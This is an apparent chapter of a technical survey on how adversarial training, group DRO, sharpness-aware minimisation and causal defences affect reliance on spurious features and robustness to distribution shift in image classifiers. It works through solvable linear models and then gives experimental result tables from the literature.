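The proofs so far give conditions under which one kind of robustness implies another. Small models with an exact formula for every loss show what can happen when those conditions don't hold. In one such model, adversarial training makes the predictor use a spurious feature that ERM would ignore. In another, training against one kind of attack can reduce the use of a spurious feature.

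### An exact formula for the adversarial loss

Moayeri and colleagues study linear regression. The inputs X are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the label is

Y = ⟨X, θ₀⟩ + W

where W is independent normal noise with variance σ_w². The true weights θ₀ are nonzero only for core features, but spurious features can correlate strongly with the core ones.

The adversarial loss of a predictor with weights θ is its adversarial risk for squared error and a budget ε:

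L(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ]

An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the features, an ℓ2 budget limits their Euclidean length, and an ℓ∞ budget limits the largest single change. The formula for L follows in three steps:

1. Let r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the error without an attack. By Hölder's inequality, an attack can change r by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some attack reaches this limit.
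2. The attacker chooses the sign that makes the error larger, so the worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
3. Since r is normal with mean zero and variance σ² = (θ − θ₀)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₀) + σ_w², the average of r² is σ² and the average of |r| is c₁σ, with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

Expanding the square gives

L(θ) = σ² + 2c₁εσ‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q²

The first term is the clean loss (the loss without an attack), and the other two penalise large weights. Moayeri and colleagues prove that L is convex, so a numerical search can find its global minimum. They model their proof on the treatment of the ℓ2 case in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020).

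### Why the attacker's norm matters

The norm that penalises the weights is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. This dual norm is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack.

Suppose that Y = X1 + noise with standard deviation 0.1, and that X2 is a spurious feature that has correlation 0.8 with X1. Both features have variance 1. With enough data, ERM finds the weights (1, 0), which have a clean loss of 0.01. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, their loss is 0.340. Reducing the weight on X1 to 0.93 lowers this to 0.322, the best result without X2. The weights (0.8, 0.2) have a clean loss of 0.026 and a length of 0.825, so the three terms of their loss under attack add up to only 0.026 + 0.106 + 0.170 = 0.302.

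Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game. If the predictor uses only core features, the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation budget on them. Giving spurious features some weight forces the attacker to divide that budget between core and spurious features.

The formula shows why this depends on the norm. Reducing the weight on X1 loses some of its signal, but because X1 and X2 are correlated, a small weight v on X2 makes up for 0.8v of the missing weight on X1. Adding this weight barely changes how far an ℓ2 attacker can shift the prediction, since the length of (0.93, v) barely grows while v is small. It gives an ℓ1 attacker no extra influence until the weight on X2 exceeds the weight on X1. But it gives an ℓ∞ attacker as much extra influence as the same weight on X1 would, while restoring less of the signal, so the best predictor against that attacker ignores X2.

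That changes if X2 has a larger scale. If X2 is multiplied by s and the attacker's budget stays the same, each unit of weight on X2 replaces 0.8s units on X1, so using X2 lowers the adversarial loss against an ℓ∞ attacker once s exceeds 1.25. The table gives the weights that minimise the adversarial loss for a budget of 0.5, and their clean loss before and after the correlation reverses.

| Attack in training | Weights on X1 and X2 | Adversarial loss | Clean loss at correlation 0.8 | Clean loss at correlation −0.8 |
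|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 1.00, 0 | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| ℓ1 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.280 | 0.044 | 0.289 |
| ℓ2 | 0.80, 0.15 | 0.292 | 0.025 | 0.121 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.93, 0 | 0.322 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| ℓ∞, with X2 three times as large | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.309 | 0.020 | 0.074 |

For the weights (0.8, 0.2), the reversal raises the clean loss from 0.026 to 0.154. It does not change the loss of any predictor that ignores X2, which is consistent with the minimax theorem for the causal predictor.

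The reversal also removes the advantage under attack. The best weights against the ℓ2 attacker now have an adversarial loss of 0.51, while the best weights that ignore X2 still have 0.32. This is consistent with the equivalence between adversarial training and DRO, because the two input distributions are at least 1.26 apart in root-mean-square Wasserstein distance, well outside the set covered by a budget of 0.5.

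### How large the budget must be

The label noise affects how soon the conflict appears. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, analyse the ℓ2 case without noise and find that the true weights remain optimal up to a threshold, which is about 0.48 in this example. Above it, the best weights have the form

θ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ₀

where λ depends on the budget. This is the formula of ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. Xing and colleagues point out that these weights don't inherit the zeros of θ₀, so features with no true effect can receive weight. With the noise in the example, any positive ℓ2 budget moves some weight to X2, but a budget of 0.1 moves only about 0.02.

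The ℓ∞ case resembles the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared the two methods on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. The two gave almost the same coefficients as the strengths of the attack and the penalty were varied.

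Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They analyse a training problem that matches adversarial training for certain losses. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks at suitable rates, the solutions approach an optimal classifier that minimises a combination of its complexity and the average ℓ1 norm of its input gradient. The ℓ1 penalty favours predictions that depend on few pixels.

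But sparsity can remove the core feature and keep the spurious one. In the example with X2 three times as large, the best predictor against an ℓ∞ budget just above 0.88 gives no weight to X1, the core feature. That budget is large, close to one standard deviation of X1.

### Simulations with more features

Moayeri and colleagues also minimised their formula numerically for two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance on the spurious features by their share of the squared weights. This share rose with the budget for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, it rose only after they increased the scale of the spurious features, and then grew with both the scale and the budget.

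In further tests with four and ten core features, the share of squared weight on spurious features under ℓ1 attacks levelled off at the proportion of spurious features among all features. These attacks act as a penalty on the largest weight, which favours equal weights, so if half the features are spurious, they receive half the squared weight. The result therefore depends on how the data are encoded, because splitting a background into more input features would increase the predictor's reliance on it.

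A test of distribution shift compared two adversarially trained predictors, one using all five features and the other using only the core features. The shift was random noise added to the part of the model that links spurious features to core ones. For the ℓ∞ attack, the spurious features had three times their usual scale. The predictor using all five features sometimes had lower loss before the shift, but it was consistently more vulnerable to the shift.

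The scale of features also matters when there is no attacker. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier with the usual penalty on squared weights favours directions in which the data vary most. In the paper's synthetic data, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and had five times the scale of the core feature. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the spurious feature. Whitening the data first, which removes correlations between features and gives every direction the same variance, made the classifier use mainly the core feature. ERM can therefore rely on a spurious feature, unlike in the regression example, where it had unlimited data and ignored X2.

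### A model in which ERM already uses the spurious feature

In the regression model, ERM does not rely on spurious features, so adversarial training cannot reduce that reliance. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study a classification model in which ERM does rely on them. The label y is 1 or −1. The core feature is normal with mean yμ₁. The spurious feature has mean yμ₂ with probability ζ and −yμ₂ otherwise, so ζ is the share of training examples in which it agrees with the label. Because the core feature is only a noisy measurement of the attribute that determines the label, the spurious feature adds information about the label when ζ exceeds 0.5, and the most accurate classifier uses both features.

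They measure how separable each feature is by

m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

where Σ is the covariance within a cluster. They call m a Mahalanobis distance, although it is the square of one. For a feature that consists of a single number, m is the squared ratio of its mean to its standard deviation. Using that feature alone, the best classifier reaches 84% accuracy on the attribute if m = 1 and 98% if m = 4.

The model without attacks comes from *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024). In its synthetic example, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 99.9% of the training data and half of the test data. Test accuracy was 52.8% when the core feature had m = 2 and the spurious feature had m = 5, 82.7% when both had m = 5, and 97.0% when the core feature had m = 5 and the spurious feature had m = 2.

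Adversarial training is hard to analyse in this model because every update to the classifier changes the attack. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with a two-stage procedure:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Move every training example a distance ε in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin, then fit a second classifier to the moved examples.

The comparison between the two classifiers uses clean test data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time. Since the attack comes from one fixed linear classifier, it moves all examples with the same label by the same amount. The moved data are therefore still a mixture of normal distributions, and the best second classifier has an exact formula.

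### When ℓ∞ perturbations help

Suppose each feature is a single number with variance 1 and the clean classifier gives both positive weight. After an ℓ∞ perturbation, the best weights are proportional to

a = μ₁ − ε for the core feature and b = cμ₂ − ε for the spurious feature

where c solves

c = tanh( ½ log(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − μ₂b(a² − εb)/(a² + b²) )

This is a special case of the theorem of Wang, Pan and Wang. It follows their proof rather than the printed theorem, which has the corresponding clean-data coefficient in two places where the proof gives c. Here c is the share of training examples near the decision boundary in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, minus the share in which it disagrees.

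The equation gives the following accuracies on balanced test data for ε = 0.1. As in the paper, the ℓ2 attacker's budget is larger by a factor of √d for d features, here √2.

| Core mean μ₁ | Spurious mean μ₂ | Agreement in training | No perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 63.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% |

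In the first row, c is 0.21 without a perturbation, so the spurious feature has about a fifth of the core feature's weight. Subtracting 0.1 from both weights removes a much larger share of the spurious weight, so the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight falls from 0.21 to 0.18 even though c rises to 0.26. The ℓ2 perturbation raises the ratio because it moves examples mostly along the core feature, which has the larger weight.

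In the third row, the clean classifier already misclassifies 72% of the minority examples, those in which the spurious feature disagrees with the label. The perturbation pushes these examples further onto the wrong side of the boundary and brings the majority examples closer to it. The second classifier gains more by protecting the majority, so it relies even more on the spurious feature, and the ratio of the weights rises from 0.89 to 1.26.

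These cases match the pattern in Wang, Pan and Wang's plots for ε = 0.01 and means from 0.5 to 3. Both kinds of perturbation can lower accuracy on balanced data if the spurious correlation is severe and the spurious feature is more separable than the core feature. An ℓ∞ perturbation can raise that accuracy if the correlation is severe but the core feature is more separable, or if the correlation is moderate, over a wide range of separabilities.

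The gains in the first two rows are only 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points, though, and at ε = 0.01 they would be less than 0.05. The loss in the third row would still be about half a point.

Wang, Pan and Wang also ran the two-stage procedure on synthetic data with two features, and the pattern of gains and losses agreed with the theory overall. A few settings showed gains under ℓ2 perturbations, which they attributed to noise because neighbouring settings did not show them. Ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, gave a similar pattern. This supports using the two-stage procedure as a stand-in for ordinary adversarial training of linear classifiers on such data, but a theory of the full procedure remains an open problem.

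It is also unclear from their plots how much of the effect comes from separability. Multiplying a feature by ten leaves m unchanged but makes a fixed ℓ∞ budget ten times smaller relative to the feature. The plots keep the variance at 1, so a more separable feature is always harder for the attacker to move. The result may therefore depend partly on scale, as in the regression model.

### From two features to real data

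The two models provide counterexamples to general claims about how these properties are related. In the ℓ2 row of the regression table, the predictor becomes more robust to attacks but less robust to distribution shift. In the ERM row, the predictor is invariant but not the hardest to attack. The classification model disproves the claim that adversarial perturbations always harm distributional robustness. Neither model compares flat and sharp solutions, and in the regression model the clean loss has the same curvature, 2Σ, at every setting of the weights.

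It is harder to tell which case applies to a given network. When Moayeri and colleagues tested their predictions on trained image networks, ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced reliance on backgrounds, which their theorem does not explain. They also note that their theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input and that training minimises the expected loss exactly.

Networks often mix the two kinds of feature. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) describes an experiment with CIFAR-10 objects whose labels correlated with handwritten digits in the same pictures. Objects and digits activated different locations in the network's feature maps, but a later layer mixed them by averaging over all locations. The ordinary network scored 69.9% on a measure where a network trained without the correlation scores close to 100%. Retraining its last layer raised the score only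 to 81.6%, because that layer received features that were already mixed.

Separability is also hard to measure in real data, and knowing it would not reveal which features are core. In *FiLoRA* (2026), spurious features alone sometimes separated the labels at least as well as core features alone. This happened on MM-IMDb, a film dataset, and RAVDESS, a dataset of emotional speech.

Wang and Wang estimate separability indirectly. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and other image datasets in which the spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% and 99.9% of examples. They then found the separabilities at which the model reproduces the networks' accuracies on balanced test data, and used these to predict accuracy at other levels of agreement. The predictions closely followed the measured accuracies, even for deep networks. But the method requires labels for the spurious feature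 and enough data to vary the correlation, so it works only for spurious features that somebody has already identified.

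## Experiments that train for one property and measure another

The solvable models show that training for one property can help or harm another, but not how large the effects are in trained neural networks. To measure the effects, researchers train networks for one property and test them for another. The choice of baseline matters because a training method changes more than the property it targets. For example, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and a network that is less accurate in general will also be less accurate on unfamiliar backgrounds.

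### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks covered two sizes (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two types of training attack (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and five budgets for each type of attack. The baselines were networks of the same two sizes with ordinary training.

One test used ImageNet-9, which merges some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. Each background comes from another picture of the same class in one version of the test set, and from a picture of a random class in the other. A network that ignored backgrounds would do equally well on both versions, so the difference in accuracy, called the background gap, measures how much a network relies on backgrounds.

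Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger background gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. An ℓ2 ResNet-50 with a budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. Both losses are relative to the network's own starting accuracy, which was lower for the adversarially trained network.

To test networks on Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer. All ten networks adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations, and six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, had a larger gap in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network of the same size. The new layer was trained on the usual training set, in which 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, so the gap depends on how this layer weighted the features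 as well as on how adversarial training had shaped them.

Another test added noise to either the object or the background and compared the losses in accuracy. Networks trained with larger ℓ2 budgets were less sensitive to the object relative to the background. ℓ∞ training had this effect on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that spurious features have a smaller effective scale on Salient ImageNet-1M because, with so many classes, a smaller change to the background is enough to suggest a wrong class. That would fit their regression model, in which ℓ∞ training makes the model rely on a spurious feature only if the feature's scale is large enough. But they inferred the difference in scale from the number and variety of classes rather than measuring it.

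### Corrupted pictures and photographs taken at home

If adversarial training makes networks rely more on backgrounds, it should do the most harm where the usual link between object and background breaks. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on two other datasets. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to whole pictures, which leaves each object in its usual setting. ObjectNet contains photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

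Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant share of accuracy on ImageNet, whatever the training method. Accuracy on ObjectNet was a smaller share of ImageNet accuracy for the adversarially trained networks than for the others, as the explanation predicts. But ObjectNet also varies the camera angle, so backgrounds may not account for the whole difference.

The share of accuracy that networks keep on corrupted pictures is not always constant. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, tested CIFAR-10 networks on nine kinds of corruption. An ordinary network kept 37% of its accuracy, one adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations kept 26%, and one trained with ℓ∞ perturbations kept 19%. In Yoo and Yoon's results on CIFAR-100, by contrast, adversarial training reduced the error on corrupted pictures. The two studies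 used different sets of corruptions and training settings, and neither supports a general rule about corruption.

Moayeri and colleagues also found that a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after slightly raising the red or green channel of every picture. Most pictures in five of the classes were tinted red, most in the other five were tinted green, and the rest had the opposite tint. The more consistently the tint matched the class, the higher the accuracy under attack. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlation was up to four times as large under attack as without one. The test pictures had the same correlation as the training pictures, so the experiment measured robustness to attacks but not to distribution shift. If the tints were reversed at test time, the network's reliance on them would lead to errors.

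### Training for the worst group

Group DRO's performance on Waterbirds depends heavily on regularisation. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ERM in several settings. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group of test images.

| Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on squared weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
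| Strong penalty, with an adjustment for group size | – | 90.5% |

With standard regularisation, both methods fit every training picture. With stronger regularisation, they have to misclassify some. ERM concentrates its errors in a small group, because this barely affects the average, and its accuracy on the worst group of training pictures fell to 35.7%. Group DRO's worst-group training accuracy was still 97.5%. Adjusting for group size then raised worst-group test accuracy by another 5.9 points, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

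A simpler method is to draw training pictures from each group equally often. In a wider search over settings by Sagawa and colleagues, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, it reached 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%).

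*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 50 random combinations of settings for each method, each run five times. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was now 85.5%. Group DRO reached 87.1%, drawing equally from each group reached 87.6%, and cutting every group to the size of the smallest reached 89.1%, using only 224 of the 4,795 training pictures. Group DRO's results had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the experiment does not establish a ranking among these three alternatives to ERM.

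The ERM score is more than 20 points higher than in the earlier study, a larger difference than any between methods in the new one. Much of group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds therefore depends on how carefully researchers tune the baseline. But this tuning used group labels, because Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set (examples held back for such choices). Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy across their four datasets by an average of 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. On MultiNLI, group DRO kept a clear lead, with 78.0% against 69.6% for the next-best method.

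### Retraining the last layer

An ordinary network can fail on the worst group even though it has learned the core features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and then replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network that had seen only grey backgrounds in training scored 95.5%, so the ordinary network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well. Even when every training background matched its bird, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% with the test backgrounds and 94% without them.

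They therefore kept all the layers of the trained network except the last and fitted a new last layer to a small dataset with groups of equal size. On standard benchmarks, this matched or outperformed the best existing methods for worst-group accuracy. It requires far less computation than training a whole network, but it still needs the balanced data.

Training a new last layer cannot recover a feature that the network has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as a simple spurious feature. The bottom half contained a harder core feature, which was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the two features agreed in every training picture, the ordinary networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer achieved high accuracy with digits and clothing, but did less well with vehicles.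 When the features agreed in 99% of the training pictures, it came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three cases.

*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) lets the new classifier use features from every layer, because networks sometimes drop core features before the last layer. This improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A low worst-group score can therefore result from missing core features or from too much weight on spurious ones, and only missing features require changes to the earlier layers.

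### Fine-tuning against Wasserstein shifts

Networks that resist pointwise attacks lose further accuracy when the attacker has a root-mean-square budget. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this loss by fine-tuning five networks from RobustBench. They trained each network for up to 20 more passes through CIFAR-10 against an attacker with a root-mean-square budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with each network identified by the paper that introduced it.

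| Original network | No attack | Pointwise attack | Root-mean-square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang et al., 2019 | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Gowal et al., 2020 | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| Cui et al., 2023 | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| Wang et al., 2023 | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

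Accuracy under the root-mean-square attack rose by 1 to 10 points for all five networks. Accuracy under the pointwise attack rose for two and fell for three. Those three had originally trained on up to 20 million extra pictures, whereas the fine-tuning used only the standard training set. Bai and colleagues suggest that avoiding this loss may require training from scratch against both attacks at once. Accuracy without an attack fell for all five networks.

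These results show that the two accuracies can move in opposite directions, even though the root-mean-square set contains the pointwise set of the same radius. The evaluation used the same kind of 20-step attack as the training, so the gains may be larger than they would be under an unfamiliar attack. Some of the gain for the first two networks may come from further training, since both of their robustness scores improved.

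### Flatness and resistance to attack

Zhang and colleagues studied whether SAM also makes networks harder to attack. They tested this with AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, using an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18. SAM used a radius of 0.4, and adversarial training used ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 128/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
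|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM raised accuracy under attack by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, between 30% and 40% of the gain from adversarial training, without reducing ordinary accuracy. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is larger in the paper's opening example, from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the baseline there used the Adam optimiser, which produced less robust networks than the stochastic gradient descent used for the ERM row above.

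The gain was much smaller in other architectures, at 2.4 points for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points for a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.5% to about 10%, while adversarial training reached 33%.

Walter and colleagues showed that a flat loss can hide adversarial examples from an attack that follows the slope of the loss. This probably does not explain all of the gain from SAM, because the gain also appeared under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels without using the slope. However, accuracy under Pixle rose only from 10.0% to 14.3%. The small attack budget is a bigger limitation. A Euclidean change of 32/255 is about 0.125, a quarter of the 0.5 used in Yoo and Yoon's attacks, and Zhang and colleagues' main experiments do not show how much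 of the gain remains at 0.5.

Adversarial training with a smaller budget also compares better with SAM than the table suggests. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of only 16/255 had an accuracy of 74.3% on unmodified images and 57.9% under AutoAttack. The SAM network with the highest accuracy under attack had 77.8% and 30.1%. Adversarial training thus almost doubled the accuracy under attack, with a loss of 3.5 points on unmodified images. SAM makes sense mainly for users who won't accept any loss of accuracy on unmodified images.

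Zhang and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. One input feature equals the label, 1 or −1, with probability p, and a small attack cannot change its sign. The other n features each have an average of only η times the label, so a small attack can reverse them. Let W be the weight on the strong feature divided by the total weight on the weak ones. Then

ERM: W = log(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη)

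adversarial training with budget ε: W rises by a factor of η/(η − ε)

SAM with small radius ρ: W rises by a factor of about 1 + 2ρ²/3

With η = 0.1, an attack budget of 0.01 raises W by 11%. SAM needs a radius of about 0.41 for the same increase, so both methods raise W, but SAM does so much more weakly. The strong feature in this model is one that is hard to change, which could be a background rather than a core feature, so the model gives no reason to expect SAM to reduce reliance on backgrounds.

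The benefits of SAM did not extend to corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, on which its accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 34.9% for ERM. Two variants of SAM did slightly better than ERM, at 36.3% and 36.7%. In a test on film reviews, SAM reduced the success rates of two attacks that replace words to reverse a classifier's verdict, one from 22.7% to 17.1% and the other from 84.1% to 74.5%.

### Weight averaging on new domains

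Averaging a network's weights over many training steps is another way to reach a flat region. In *SWAD* (2021), Cha and colleagues averaged the weights from every step in a period chosen with validation data. The resulting networks were more accurate in unseen domains, such as a new style of picture, than networks trained with ERM or SAM. The paper also bounds the risk in a new domain by a term that flatness reduces plus a term for the difference between the training domains and the new one.

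In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Ramé and colleagues criticised this explanation because flatness does not reduce the difference between domains, which is the same problem as in Yoo and Yoon's bound. They also found that SAM could reach flatter minima than weight averaging and still be less accurate in new domains. On their account, averaging helps because it acts like combining the predictions of several different models, whose errors partly cancel out. SAM produces a single model, so it lacks this benefit.

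### Causal methods under attack

Some researchers trace adversarial examples to spurious correlations. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) divide the causes of a picture into content, which determines the label, and style, which does not. They argue that networks are easy to attack because they rely on the association between style and label, which an attacker can alter. Their method adds a second classifier to adversarial training, which predicts the label from the part of the features that represents style. This classifier is trained to be accurate on both original and attacked pictures, so that the association between style and label stays similar under attack.

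Adding CausalAdv to standard adversarial training raised a wide residual network's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 49.6% to 51.6%. Adding it to TRADES, a version of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for original and attacked pictures, raised accuracy from 52.5% to 54.1%. In a smaller network, adding CausalAdv to standard adversarial training lowered accuracy on original pictures from 83.6% to 80.4%, while adding it to TRADES barely changed that accuracy.

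These gains don't show that the networks became causally invariant. The method has no labels for style and no separate environments. It defines style as directions in the features that are orthogonal, in a suitable sense, to those the main classifier uses, and assumes a normal distribution around them. The main experiments used three standard datasets and tested only attacks, not new environments. The extra classifier may help partly by preventing overfitting, since the gain was larger late in training. By then, accuracy under a 20-step attack had fallen to 46.4% with standard adversarial training but was still 51.8% with CausalAdv.

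The explanation also seems to conflict with the experiments of Moayeri and colleagues, in which ℓ2 adversarial training increased reliance on backgrounds and a spurious tint protected against attacks. The two can be compatible if they concern different spurious features. An attacker can easily change a faint texture that correlates with the label, but not a whole background. Making a network robust could then reduce its use of the texture and increase its use of the background.

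### A certified defence with an invariance penalty

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, measured both adversarial robustness and performance in a new environment. Their method, GLEAN, builds on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the most common class has probability p_A and the next one p_B, then no Euclidean change shorter than

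(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.12 and probabilities of 99% and 1%, this certified radius is 0.28. It is a lower limit on the minimal adversarial perturbation.

GLEAN adds the noise to learned features instead of pixels. Its encoder, the part of the network that computes these features, never turns a change in the pixels into a larger change in the features, so the radius also holds for the picture. An IRM penalty is meant to make the encoder select invariant features.

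One test used Coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and colour is a spurious cue. The colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures. The table compares GLEAN with the best of four existing certified defences on this and two similar tests. The average radius counts every wrong answer as zero.

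| Task and spurious feature | Accuracy, best baseline | Accuracy, GLEAN | Average radius, best baseline | Average radius, GLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 27.2% | 64.3% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Smiling, hair colour | 31.0% | 62.0% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Animal or vehicle, drawing style | 33.0% | 63.0% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

All of the baselines scored below the 50% expected from guessing, because they followed a correlation that was reversed in the test. They have no term that encourages invariance, so GLEAN's large advantage is unsurprising. Qiao and colleagues also removed the IRM penalty from their own method, which lowered performance in all three tests. That comparison is better evidence that the penalty matters.

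The higher average radius comes largely from fewer wrong answers. Dividing each average radius by the accuracy gives the average for correctly classified pictures alone. On the animal and vehicle task, that average is 0.33 for GLEAN and between 0.37 and 0.46 for the four baselines. On the smiling task, it is 0.38 for GLEAN and 0.39 for the simplest baseline. The invariance penalty helped the network classify more pictures correctly in the new environment, but did not generally make its correct answers harder to change.

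The certificate covers small changes to a picture but not the distribution shift. Qiao and colleagues prove that pictures from two environments have the same certified radius if the encoder gives them the same features, but they do not prove that the encoder finds the causal features. The animal and vehicle test set had only 200 pictures.

### One perturbation for each environment

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used adversarial training to pursue invariance. Their method, domain-wise adversarial training, finds one perturbation for each environment and adds it to every picture from that environment. The shared perturbation is meant to capture what the pictures have in common, such as grass in the background, more than the shapes of individual objects.

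For small budgets, both kinds of adversarial training add a penalty to the ordinary risk:

separate perturbations: ε · E[‖∇ℓ‖]

one shared perturbation: ε · ‖E[∇ℓ]‖

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the gradients of two pictures are 1 and −1, the average size is 1, but the size of the average is 0, because no shared change raises both losses. The IRM penalty also takes an average over each environment before measuring its size. Xin and colleagues show that it is the square of a reweighted version of the shared penalty, with an extra term for the network's constants. The two penalties are not equivalent in general, so the link motivates the method without guaranteeing invariance.

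The experiments compared the method with others on four benchmarks that test models in environments not seen in training. Among these, NICO contains objects in different contexts, PACS contains pictures in different styles, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different locations. The Wasserstein method in the table penalizes the attacker in proportion to the squared distance it moves each example.

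| Training | Coloured MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 57.9% | 68.2% | 80.4% | 26.1% |
| Group DRO | 61.2% | 71.0% | 80.4% | 36.8% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |
| Domain-wise adversarial training | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

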